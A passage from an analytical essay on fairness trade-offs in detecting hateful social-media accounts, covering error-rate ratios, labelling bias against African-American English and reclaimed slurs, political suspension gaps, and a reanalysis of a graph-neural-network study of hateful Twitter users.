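The platform can divide the factor among the three measures but can't get rid of it. If it split the factor evenly, each measure would differ between the groups by a factor of about 1.26, and the 2% group would have a false positive rate of 0.085%, a precision of 92% and a false negative rate of 53%.

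The odds ratio for COMPAS was about 1.6, so the conflict in this example is larger in relative terms, although the base rates differ by one percentage point instead of twelve. When a trait is rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the base rates, which can be large even when the base rates are only a few percentage points apart. For example, the shares of tweets from India and Kenya that are hateful differ by 1.5 percentage points, but one is more than eight times the other.

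### What a real classifier can reach

The equation shows which combinations of figures are consistent with one another. It doesn't show that any particular classifier can produce them.

In a group where 1% of accounts are hateful, a classifier needs to flag hateful accounts at 891 times the rate at which it flags innocent ones to reach 90% precision. In a group where 2% are hateful, the ratio needs to be only 441. The last column of the table assumes a ratio of 891 in both groups. Suppose instead that the classifier achieves only 441 in the 2% group while still catching 60% of hateful accounts, perhaps because that group's slang is harder to interpret. To equalise the error rates without missing more hateful accounts, the platform would have to make the classifier less accurate for the 1% group, doubling its false positive rate to 0.136%. Precision would then be about 82% in the 1% group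 and 90% in the 2% group.

To reduce false positives in the 2% group, a platform would normally raise the threshold for that group, which tends to increase precision. The false negative rate would then be above 40% but probably below 70%. It would reach 70% only if the platform kept precision down at 90%, which would mean passing over accounts that the classifier had scored as more likely to be hateful than some the platform suspended.

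Matsui Smola and Smola give a method for working out what a particular score can achieve. The designer allows each group its own threshold, drawn at random from a set of possible thresholds. A standard optimisation program then looks for the mix that best separates the two classes while keeping the inequality between groups within a chosen limit. They tried this on COMPAS and two sets of income data, with ten random splits of each. In all 30 cases, requiring exactly equal error rates did not worsen classification for the group whose outcomes were harder to predict, since no threshold on the score could have separated its two classes any better. It did worsen classification for the other group. High incomes and reoffending are far more common than hateful accounts, so a platform would have to repeat the calculation with its own scores.

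### Differences and ratios

Auditors often compare groups by subtracting one group's rate from another's. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a paper on facial images, defines the disparity in false positive rates as the highest group's rate minus the lowest's. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which covers eight domains, also reports equalized odds as a difference and uses a ratio only to compare the share of each group selected.

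An audit of this kind would miss the doubled risk in the example, because a gap of 0.07 percentage points looks negligible. The audit may even be impossible to fail. At a base rate of 2% and a precision of 90%, the false positive rate can't exceed 0.23%, even if the classifier catches every hateful account. A platform could wrongly suspend nobody in one group and the largest possible number in the other, and still pass a test that allows a gap of five percentage points. Precision in the group with the 2% base rate would have to fall below 29% for the platform to fail.

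*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) gives a general argument for comparing groups' error rates by their ratio. Error rates of 51% and 50% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 2% and 1%, but people in the worse-off group face 2% more risk in the first case and 100% more in the second. Epidemiologists call this ratio relative risk.

Ratios, however, become unstable when the lower rate is close to zero, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out in an audit of face verification. An auditor who checked 10,000 innocent accounts in each group of the example would expect about seven false positives in one group and 14 in the other, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. With 100,000 accounts in each, the auditor would expect about 67 and 136, which would be much stronger evidence of a real difference. The face verification audit also uses a steadier measure, the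 worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. With only two groups, though, this is just the square root of the ordinary ratio, or 1.42 in the example.

A ratio can also make a trivial risk look serious. Than deals with this by setting a floor and dividing the higher rate by the floor whenever the lower rate is below it. In the example, the ratio stays at 2.02 with a floor of 0.05%, but the figure falls to 1.36 with a floor of 0.1% and to 0.14 with a floor of 1%, which would count as no problem. A platform has to decide whether a risk of one in several hundred is negligible. The risk may well seem negligible to each user, but if each group had 100 million accounts, the 2% group would suffer about 67,000 more wrongful suspensions than the 1% group.

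Finally, the ratio depends on whether the auditor compares suspension rates or the rates at which users keep their accounts. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. In the first version of the example, the platform suspends 0.67% of one group and 1.33% of the other, a ratio of 0.5. The shares that keep their accounts are 99.3% and 98.7%, a ratio of 0.99. It seems best to state each measure as the rate of the harm, which for an innocent user is the chance of being suspended.

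### Do small tolerances remove the conflict?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners seldom need exact equality, and that many models can satisfy all three criteria if small gaps are allowed.

In the first, a calculation, they let precision and both error rates take any value in whole percentage points, and counted the combinations that satisfied Chouldechova's equation in both groups with gaps between the groups no larger than a given tolerance. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions whenever the base rates were less than 20 points apart. Solutions were most common near base rates of 50%, and there were more for 40% and 50% than for 10% and 20%.

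We can learn little from this part about platforms where hateful accounts are rare. The tolerances are differences, so they hardly restrict false positive rates when the base rate is 1% or 2%. The grid is also too coarse, with no values between 0% and 1%, where both of the example's false positive rates lie.

The second part is an experiment on five data sets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and a US household survey. (*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) mistakenly cites it as a study of 18 data sets.) Bell and colleagues paired 16 outcomes with attributes such as sex, race or education, making 32 pairs. For each pair, they used an optimisation program to look for a list of people, of a given length and with a precision of up to 70%, that treated the groups similarly. Here they defined similarity by ratio, so each group's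 precision and error rates had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They chose ratios because a five-point test would allow false positive rates of 0.2% and 4%, which they thought few practitioners would want. For 29 of the 32 pairs, the program found a suitable list for at least one length.

That is a more demanding test, and the result is impressive. But the program used everyone's true outcome to choose the lists, so the experiment shows only that fair lists exist. Bell and colleagues leave open whether a classifier could find them. The base rates in the experiment also run from 5.3% to 78% overall, and the lowest for any single group is 4.2%, so they don't resemble those of hateful accounts.

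The three failures fit the rule about odds. One was an exam in Ukrainian, where the base rates for women and men were 4.3% and 10.7%, a gap of 6.4 points. Bell and colleagues found solutions for long commutes in New York, even though the gap between racial groups was 20.6 points. They attribute such contrasts to how close the base rates are to 50%. The ratio of the base-rate odds could also explain this one, since it is about 2.7 for the exam and 2.4 for the commutes. Only four of the 32 pairs have a ratio above 2.5, and three of those are the failures. The fourth is diabetes, where the ratio is about 11 and only very short lists worked. Short lists miss most positive cases in every group, so the false negative rates can easily be similar.

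By this standard, the example's ratio of 2.02 should be manageable, and it is in the version with equal error rates. That version passes because a precision of 95% is only 1.05 times a precision of 90%, and it would pass a five-point difference test as well. The version with equal precision and equal false negative rates fails, because one false positive rate is twice the other. Bell and colleagues are therefore right that the theorem doesn't stop a platform with a good enough classifier from giving both groups the same error rates and keeping precision within five points.

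There are two reasons not to read too much into the small gap in precision. First, the groups look more alike when compared by precision than by the share of suspended users who are innocent. That share is 10% in the 1% group and 5.2% in the 2% group, a ratio of 1.9. Second, the gap is small only because precision is high. If precision were 50% in the 1% group, equal error rates would make it 67% in the 2% group, which fails both tests.

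A precision of 90% may be optimistic. Meta reports about 90% for its content removals, but that figure covers all types of violation. Tonneau and colleagues tested public models on the random tweets in *HateDay* and found no language or country in which the best model had both a precision above 50% and a false negative rate below 50%. The models' average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, had a mean of 9.4%, compared with 40% on the data sets that researchers usually use for testing. The models often mistook merely offensive tweets for hateful ones. They were available in August 2024 and judged single tweets. A platform with newer models and whole account histories should do better, but these results don't show whether it would reach 90%.

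Theoretical work on approximate fairness has the same problem with differences. The approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues defines "nearly equal" base rates by subtraction, so 1% and 2% are only 0.01 apart. Matsui Smola and Smola give a lower limit on unfairness, which they measure as the gap in the share of accounts flagged plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates. This total must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the shares of hateful and innocent accounts flagged. That minimum is 0.6 percentage points in the example, and would be about seven with COMPAS's base rates and an equally good classifier. Both results are correct, but a reader who concluded from them that the conflict fades for rare traits would overlook the doubled risk.

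Dai and Xiao want researchers to keep using conflicting criteria and to define tolerance bands for them. This could work for a platform if the bands are ratios of harms. A band of a few percentage points would allow almost any inequality in false positive rates.

The conflict can also be resolved if the base rates themselves change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who decide whether to obey a rule based on how the classifier will treat them. It proves that equal error rates and equal precision can then both hold, even if the groups differ in how burdensome they find compliance and in how informative their data are. By Chouldechova's equation, a classifier that produces both true and false positives can achieve this only if the base rates end up equal. On a platform, the threat of suspension would have to deter users until hateful accounts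 were equally common in both groups. The proof shows that this is possible but doesn't establish that any platform's rules would achieve it.

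## Do groups really differ in how many hateful accounts they contain?

The conflict in Chouldechova's theorem arises only when base rates differ between groups. The last section's example assumed rates of 1% and 2%, but a platform cannot look up the true rates because it has only labels. If annotators understand one group's posts less well than another's, their labeling errors can create or hide a difference between the groups' measured rates.

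### How a small labelling error doubles a base rate

Suppose groups A and B have a million accounts each, and 1% of the accounts in each group are hateful. Annotators label group A perfectly. In group B they recognise every hateful account, but they also label 1% of the innocent accounts as hateful, perhaps because they misread the group's slang. Group B has 990,000 innocent accounts, so 9,900 of them get a wrong label. A developer trains a classifier that reproduces the labels exactly, and the platform suspends every account it flags.

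| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful accounts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Accounts labelled hateful, and suspended | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| Base rate according to the labels | 1% | 1.99% |
| Precision according to the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Both error rates according to the labels | 0% | 0% |
| True precision | 100% | 50.3% |
| True false positive rate | 0% | 1% |

Measured against the recorded labels, the classifier is calibrated and has equal precision and equal error rates across groups. The theorem permits this even though the recorded base rates differ, because the classifier has no recorded false positives. But about half of the suspended users in group B are actually innocent. A better model wouldn't help, because this one has already learned everything it can from the labels. The only visible warning is that the platform suspends twice as many accounts in B, and the platform could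 reply that B has twice as many hateful accounts on record.

An error of 1% matters this much because hateful accounts are rare. If a share *p* of accounts are hateful, and annotators miss a share *u* of those and wrongly label a share *w* of the others, then

recorded base rate = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

When *p* is 1%, a *w* of 1% nearly doubles the recorded base rate. When *p* is 40%, about the level of reoffending in the COMPAS data, the same error raises it only to 40.6%.

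Real classifiers also make mistakes when measured against the labels. In the last section's example, a classifier had a precision of 90% and a false negative rate of 40% in groups with base rates of 1% and 2%. Suppose that the second group's true base rate is also 1%, that half of its hateful labels are wrong, and that the classifier flags wrongly labelled accounts at the same rate as hateful ones. In that group, it then flags 6,000 hateful accounts and 7,333 innocent ones, a true precision of 45%. An innocent user in this group is 11 times as likely to be suspended as one in the other group, but an audit based on the labels would give a ratio of two. Making the recorded error rates equal would only reduce the true ratio to about ten, so the choice of fairness criterion hardly matters when the labels are this bad.

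Annotators can also make a group's rate of hateful accounts look lower than it is. If 2% of a group's accounts are hateful and annotators miss half of them, the recorded base rate is 1%, so equal recorded rates don't prove that two groups have equal true rates. A platform can't work out the true rate from the labels alone, because group B's faulty labels give a recorded rate of 1.99%, and accurate labels would give the same rate if 1.99% of accounts were hateful.

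### Definitions, samples and reports

Even careful annotators will record different base rates if they work from different definitions of hate. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran all five on the same tweets, some in African-American English (AAE), a dialect common among but not unique to black Americans, and some in Standard American English. A classifier trained to find racism, mostly on anti-Muslim examples, flagged 0.1% of the AAE tweets and 0.3% of the others. One trained on a different dataset classed 4.9% of the AAE tweets as hate speech, 2.6 times the rate of 1.9% for the others. Which group appeared more hateful therefore depended on the dataset used to train the classifier.

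Results from commercial moderation services also depend on the dataset. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services on four datasets. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless texts in one dataset and 41% in another. Some of that gap reflects how hard the texts are to classify, but definitions of hate also vary widely among datasets and services, and some services don't define their categories clearly.

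The choice of accounts or posts to label matters too. Because hate is rare, researchers often collect posts that contain words from a list and have annotators label only those. Davidson and colleagues point out that one such list over-sampled AAE because some of its words were common on Twitter and typical of that dialect. The form of the n-word that ends in "a" was 15 times as frequent in their AAE tweets as in the others. A random sample avoids this problem, but annotators have to read many harmless posts for every hateful one.

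When a platform finds hateful accounts through user reports, as Meta increasingly does, its users choose the sample. Those reports can give a different picture once someone has checked them. On X, users can propose a "Community Note" on a post they consider misleading, and X publishes the note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 proposed notes. Republicans had written the post in 60% of cases, or 1.5 times as often as Democrats. Among notes rated as helpful, they had written the post 2.3 times as often. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 were rated as helpful, so the number of complaints would have been a very poor guide to how often he posted misleading claims.

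### Two studies of African-American English

Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers that put tweets in African American English (AAE) into a negative class more often than tweets in Standard American English, in all but one of the comparisons with a statistically significant difference. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each of two collections, 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in Standard American English. One classifier labeled 17% of the AAE tweets "offensive", compared with 6.5% of the Standard American English tweets.

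They then compared only tweets that contained the same word, to see whether differences in vocabulary explained the gap. The gap usually shrank but remained. Among tweets with the n-word ending in "a", one classifier labeled 58% of the AAE tweets and 65% of the others as hate speech, which reversed the original gap. Among tweets with the b-word, another classifier labeled 7.4% of the AAE tweets and 2.7% of the others as hate speech.

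These are rates of flagging, and without correct labels for the tweets, we cannot tell how many flags were mistakes. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a real difference in abusive content between the two collections. But they expected any real difference in racist language to be in the opposite direction, since black Americans are often its targets.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) did measure errors, using two of the same datasets. Among tweets without the "offensive" label, a classifier trained on the first dataset misclassified 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. For the abusive language category in the second dataset, the corresponding false positive rates were 26% and 4.5%.

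The gap of 46% to 9% is for offensive language, not hate. The first dataset had a separate category for hate speech, and the false positive rate for that category was lower for AAE (0.8%) than for white-aligned English (3.8%). In the second dataset, it was higher for AAE (1.7% against 0.8%). A platform that suspends people only for hate should pay more attention to these smaller and inconsistent gaps than to the figures for offensive language. It also needs to be confident that its annotators can tell hate from swearing.

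Sap and colleagues counted errors against the annotators' labels, so a wrong label that the classifier reproduced would count as correct. The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), even though its false positive rate on AAE tweets was 46%. Both figures can be right only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, which left very few that could be recorded as false positives. If many of those labels were wrong, the true false positive rate was probably even higher than 46%.

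Sap and colleagues tested whether the annotators contributed to the problem by showing 1,351 tweets to three separate sets of online workers. One set saw only the tweet, another also learned its likely dialect, and the third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.1% for those who knew the dialect and 30.1% for those encouraged to consider race.

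The same tweets therefore got different labels depending on what annotators knew about the author, which is strong evidence that labels are unstable but weaker evidence that the original labels were wrong. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A later study gives more reason to suspect bias. It found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-black language toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 review by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, two of whom work for a company called Tuteliq. Annotators like these would raise the recorded base rate for AAE speakers and could lower another group's.

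### Do language models make the same mistake?

Classifiers in 2019 relied heavily on individual words. Large language models can take much more context into account, and platforms now use them to moderate posts and produce labels, but these models still treat dialect as a sign of toxicity.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models rate the same sentences in AAE and in Standard American English. The AAE versions got higher average toxicity ratings from 18 of the models and higher average anger ratings from all 19. Because the sentences were matched, a real difference in what the two groups write can't explain this result, though it could explain the one Davidson and colleagues found. But a higher toxicity rating doesn't necessarily put a post over a platform's threshold for hate, so we can't get a value for *w* from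 this result.

In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had language models label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had a higher false positive rate for African American English (AAE). Telling the models about the dialect made them assign AAE tweets to negative classes more often, whereas human annotators in the study by Sap and colleagues became more lenient when told. A platform therefore can't assume that a remedy that worked on human annotators will work on its models.

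Some moderation tools err in the other direction. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 image-generation requests in five English dialects, then tested filters that screen such requests. One open-source filter flagged 16% of harmless requests in Standard American English, 32% in AAE and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught 27% of toxic requests in AAE, compared with 30% in Standard American English. A platform that used such a tool to label accounts would record too few hateful accounts among speakers of AAE.

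When Kim and colleagues retrained the open-source filter on equal numbers of examples from each dialect, the penalty disappeared. This is encouraging, but the dialect versions were machine-generated and the filters screened for sexual and violent images, among other things, so the penalty might be harder to remove for real users' posts.

### When members of the group disagree

Slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use are harder for software to classify than dialect. *HateCheck*, a set of test sentences for hate classifiers, includes harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. According to Sabadin and colleagues, four systems tested in 2021 got only about 18% to 40% of these right, though they handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two older classifiers on harmless examples of queer slang, and they labelled 8% and 31% of the examples toxic.

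In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems on 300 posts that contained the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed. The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the n-word, nearly all the systems scored below 0. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers designed it to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts.

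Explicit definitions improved some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved a good deal when the prompt stated that reclaimed language was allowed. But it also gave lower scores to derogatory uses of the slurs, so the change would have let through more real abuse. Chance and Chang tested systems from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do better.

Better models may not solve the problem, because the people who judged the posts disagreed too. The posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judged slurs aimed at their own communities. On a similar scale, their agreement with one another was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Chance and Chang compared the models with the majority vote, but where annotators barely agree, the majority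 may depend on which few people happened to take part, and no model could reliably match such a majority.

Hiring annotators from the affected group is therefore a good way to catch outsiders' misunderstandings, but it won't always produce one correct label. The worked example assumed that each account either was or wasn't hateful. For an account whose only suspect posts contain reclaimed slurs, that may depend on a rule the platform has to write. If the rule forbids such words whoever uses them, the groups that have reclaimed them will have higher base rates and the labels will be accurate, so any objection would be to the rule itself.

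Almost all of this research is about single posts, although Ahmed and colleagues, discussed next, classified users. The review by Sabadin and colleagues includes one exception, a study of prominent drag queens in the United States. A widely used toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored playful insults among friends as hostile.

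### Political groups

Some gaps in base rates may reflect real differences between groups rather than bad labels. Hateful accounts often express opinions about other groups, so communities that form around political opinions could easily differ in how much hate they post. Sharing a dialect gives no comparable reason to expect a difference.

The best evidence on political groups concerns misinformation. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Mosleh and colleagues examined 9,000 Twitter users who had posted in October 2020 about that year's presidential election. Half had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump group and 4.5% of the pro-Biden group.

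Before the election, the users with Trump hashtags had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. This held whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. Another article, from MIT Sloan, adds that it held even when only Republicans rated them. A politically neutral rule against low-quality news would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters.

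The study shows that a neutral rule could have produced the gap, but not that one did. Twitter may have suspended many of these accounts for other reasons, and the researchers say they can't rule out bias by the platform. David Rand, one of the researchers, argues that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias in either direction. That seems right, and it also applies to group B in the worked example. In both cases, the platform suspended one group much more often than the other, and the suspension counts alone can't show whether the users' behaviour or the platform's mistakes caused the difference.

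Research on Community Notes gives more support to the view that the difference in behaviour is real. Republicans' posts received 1.5 times as many proposed notes as Democrats' posts, and 2.3 times as many notes that were rated helpful, which requires support from people with opposing views. If Democrats had simply been keener to complain about Republicans, the ratio should have fallen at that stage. Users rated 10.4% of the proposed notes on Republicans' posts as helpful, compared with 6.8% for Democrats. Posting volume doesn't explain the difference either, because Democrats wrote more of the tweets in a random sample than Republicans did.

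None of this is evidence that either party's supporters post more hate. Hate is harder to check than a false claim, because people who disagree about politics may disagree about what counts as hate. A platform could still use the same method by having annotators with opposing politics label the same accounts. If the groups still differed in how many accounts both sides considered hateful, annotator bias would be a less likely explanation.

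### Who counts as a member of the group

Platforms usually don't know a user's race, dialect or party, and the law may limit what they can collect. Researchers have to infer these traits, and their method affects the disparity they find.

Both 2019 studies relied on a language model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets with a known location and US census data on who lived there. The model learned which words were typical of areas with many black or white residents, and used them to estimate how closely a tweet's language matched each group's. Davidson and colleagues counted users as writers of African American English (AAE) if their tweets averaged at least 80% on this measure. This method leaves out the many black Americans who write mostly in standard English, and includes some people who aren't black.

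Errors in assigning accounts to groups make the groups look more alike if the errors are unrelated to hate. Suppose two groups are the same size, their true base rates are 1% and 2%, and a random fifth of each group's accounts are assigned to the other group. The measured rates will be 1.2% and 1.8%, so the ratio between them shrinks from 2 to 1.5.

Inferring users' group from their language can also exaggerate a disparity, because the words that reveal the group may also trigger the classifier. Suppose 30% of a group's members write in a dialect, and innocent dialect writers have a 3% risk of suspension while everyone else innocent has a 1% risk. The risk for the group's innocent members is then 1.6%, or 1.6 times the risk outside the group. A researcher who identifies members by their dialect will find only the 30% who use it and report that the group's risk is three times as high.

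Sap and colleagues found that tweets inferred to be in African American English (AAE) were more than twice as likely as white-aligned ones to be classed as offensive. When they repeated the test with 374 black and 3,184 white users who had stated their own race, the black users' tweets were 1.5 times as likely to be classed as offensive. The first ratio compares dialects and the second compares racial groups, so neither is wrong. A platform should use the ratio for the group it wants to protect, whether that is black users or people who write in AAE.

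Political affiliation raises the same problem. Renault and colleagues inferred it from the accounts that users followed, using two established methods, and had a language model read users' tweets when the two disagreed or one was unavailable. They kept only users on whom at least two of the three methods agreed. This combination gave the ratio of 2.3, while the established methods gave 1.7 and 2.1 on their own. The direction is the same each time, but a platform would need to know the size of the difference to adjust its thresholds.

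### How much of a recorded gap is real?

People who think most gaps are artefacts of labelling can point out that language models rate a sentence as more toxic when it is written in AAE, that annotators change their minds when they learn who wrote a tweet, and that the gap between two sets of tweets can change direction with the definition of abuse. If they are right, a platform should correct its labels before it studies the trade-offs in Chouldechova's theorem, because the corrected base rates may be close enough for the conflict to be small.

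Their opponents can reply that biased labels don't prove equal behaviour. A group may have both a higher true base rate and a higher error rate in its labels. If a platform equalised suspension rates because it wrongly assumed that all groups were equally hateful, it would have to spare hateful accounts in one group or suspend innocent ones in another. The studies of misinformation show that this assumption can be false for at least one kind of rule-breaking, even when the judges come from both political sides.

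The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask how much labelling error it would take to produce a given gap. If 1% of accounts are hateful in both groups, annotators need to mislabel only one in 100 innocent accounts in one group to record a rate of 2% there. The gap in Twitter suspensions would take a far larger error, though not an impossible one. If 4.5% of users had deserved suspension in both political groups, Twitter would have had to suspend about 16% of innocent Trump supporters to reach their 19.6% suspension rate.

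The difference in percentage points is more useful than the ratio for judging whether a gap between groups is real, although the ratio better measures how unequally innocent users suffer. Mislabelling could easily cause a gap of one point between speakers of two dialects, and the matched experiments give good reason to suspect it. A platform should treat such a gap as a probable labelling error until people who know the dialect have relabelled a random sample of accounts from both groups. If a gap remains after relabelling, or is too wide for any plausible rate of mislabelling to explain, the platform has to accept that the groups differ and decide which kind of inequality to allow.

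## What did the study that tested fairness in detecting hateful users find?

Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale trained seven models to find hateful Twitter users and compared how often the models wrongly flagged African-Americans and everyone else (*Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection*, 2021; revised version in *EPJ Data Science*, 2022). Their best model wrongly flagged no African-Americans, and they concluded that the fairest classifier was also the most accurate. But the published figures imply that this model flagged no African-American users at all, so it also missed every one whom annotators had labelled hateful.

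### Who was in the data

Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues had collected the data in October 2017 for *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018). Their program followed retweets from user to user and gathered 100,386 users, with up to 200 recent tweets each. To limit the drawbacks of random samples and keyword searches, they marked everyone who had used any of 23 terms typical of hate groups, such as "white genocide". They then scored every user from 0 to 1 by how closely retweets tied them to the marked users, and selected up to 1,500 users from each quarter of that range.

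Three to five online workers judged the whole profile of each of 4,972 users and labelled 544 of them hateful. (Ahmed and colleagues count 4,438 users as not hateful, but the released data contain 4,427, according to StellarGraph's *Detection of Twitter users who use hateful lexicon using graph machine learning*.) The 10.9% share of hateful users is not Twitter's base rate, because the sampling targeted users close to the marked users.

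The labels may also be broader than a platform's grounds for suspension. The workers judged whether an account endorsed humiliating, derogatory or insulting content about a group, or supported narratives such as Holocaust denial. By mid-January 2018, Twitter had suspended only 96 of the 544 accounts labelled hateful, either because its rules were narrower or because it had missed the others.

To find African-American users, Ahmed and colleagues used the same language model as the two 2019 studies of dialect. They selected 168 users whose tweets averaged above 0.8 on the model's African-American category, then checked the tweets by hand and dropped 32 of the users. Annotators had labelled eight of the remaining 136 as hateful. Nobody checked the other 4,836 users in this way, so the comparison group probably includes some African-American users. The language model had done very well in its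 developers' own test, but Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it did much less well on other data.

### What the network adds

Ribeiro and colleagues found that hateful users used fewer words related to hate, anger and terrorism than other users did. One tweet they discuss contains no hateful word, but a profile with white-supremacist imagery posted it in reply to a tweet about the Holocaust. Hateful users were easier to recognise by their connections, since 41% of their retweets were of other hateful users.

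Three of the seven models (a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network) don't use these connections, only the tweets and figures on activity, such as how often someone posts. A second neural network also uses measures of the user's position in the network of users, such as how many people retweet them, which the researchers calculated beforehand.

The last three are versions of a graph neural network called GraphSAGE. It represents each user as a list of numbers that summarises the user's tweets and activity. It then takes a sample of the users connected to that person, combines their lists into one and merges the result with the person's own list. Repeating this step brings in the neighbours' neighbours, and GraphSAGE turns the final list into a score. It learns during training how to combine the lists. One version averages the neighbours' lists, another (max pooling)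 keeps the highest values, and the third (attention) learns to give some neighbours more weight than others.

The roughly 95,000 users without labels still help, because the program uses their tweets as information about the people around them. The program also learns a rule for combining lists, so it can score a new user straight away, whereas some older methods have to recalculate the whole network.

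Ahmed and colleagues also hoped to improve fairness. African-Americans on social media tend to be connected to one another, so a model might learn from these connections that a word is harmless in one community and hateful in another, without anyone recording users' race.

The researchers measured fairness by false positive rates. They considered false positives the most important error because hate classifiers had a record of wrongly flagging minorities, the people the software was supposed to protect. They rejected requiring a model to flag the same share of each group, because a model can do that while flagging the wrong people, and because some groups, such as white supremacists, do post more hate. The 2021 version requires only that the false positive rate for African-Americans be no higher than the rate for everyone else.

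### The published results

The first table shows how well each model found hateful users in the whole labelled sample. Recall is the share of hateful users that the model flags, or 100% minus the false negative rate. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful user scores higher than a randomly chosen user who isn't hateful.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
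|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.1% | 37.6% | 82.1% | 51.6 | 89.9% |
| Support vector machine | 81.6% | 34.8% | 77.6% | 48.0 | 87.6% |
| Neural network, no connections | 84.1% | 40.6% | 75.7% | 51.7 | 88.2% |
| Neural network with network measures | 87.2% | 45.3% | 68.8% | 54.2 | 87.2% |
| GraphSAGE, max pooling | 84.2% | 40.3% | 80.9% | 53.4 | 90.2% |
| GraphSAGE, attention | 84.8% | 40.6% | 82.3% | 54.3 | 90.8% |
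| GraphSAGE, averaging | 87.4% | 46.1% | 76.8% | 57.5 | 90.8% |

GraphSAGE with averaging has the best F1, but the gain from using connections is modest. Logistic regression, the simplest model, has an AUC within a point of GraphSAGE's. Ribeiro and colleagues had reported better results for GraphSAGE on the same labels, with an F1 of 67.0% and an AUC of 95.4%. Ahmed and colleagues give that earlier F1 as 54%, which is close to the earlier paper's result for a different task, predicting which accounts Twitter would suspend.

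The second table compares false positives for the five neural networks. Ahmed and colleagues didn't include the other two models in this comparison.

| Model | False positives among 128 African-Americans | False positive rate, African-Americans | False positive rate, others | Accuracy on all 136 African-Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no connections | 26 | 20.3% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
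| Neural network with network measures | 13 | 10.2% | 10.5% | 86.0% |
| GraphSAGE, max pooling | 5 | 3.9% | 15.7% | 91.7% |
| GraphSAGE, attention | 1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 93.9% |
| GraphSAGE, averaging | 0 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 94.2% |

Some of the published false positive rates are slightly too low. Dividing the number of false positives among other users by the 4,299 who were not labelled hateful gives rates up to about half a percentage point higher, which makes little difference.

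The neural network with network measures comes closest to equal false positive rates, at 10.2% and 10.5% for the two groups. GraphSAGE with averaging wrongly flags about one in nine of the other users and no African-Americans. Ahmed and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a lower rate for African-Americans could be justified as a remedy for past bias, which is an argument for a different criterion from the one they set out to test.

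The bias of the first neural network is also less certain than it looks. It wrongly flagged 26 of the 128 African-Americans, about six more than if it had wrongly flagged them at the same rate as other users. Chance alone would produce 26 or more false positives roughly one time in twelve. But the fall from 26 false positives to zero is too large to be due to chance.

### What happened to the eight users labelled hateful

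Ahmed and colleagues do not list how many hateful African-American users each model missed, but the numbers can be calculated from their second table. The first neural network's accuracy of 80.9% on 136 users means it made 26 errors. All 26 were false positives, so it missed no hateful users. The other four models made about 19, 11, 8 and 8 errors, of which 13, 5, 1 and 0 were false positives, leaving about 6, 6, 7 and 8 misses. The counts for max pooling and attention could be off by one, because their published accuracies don't correspond to a whole number of users.

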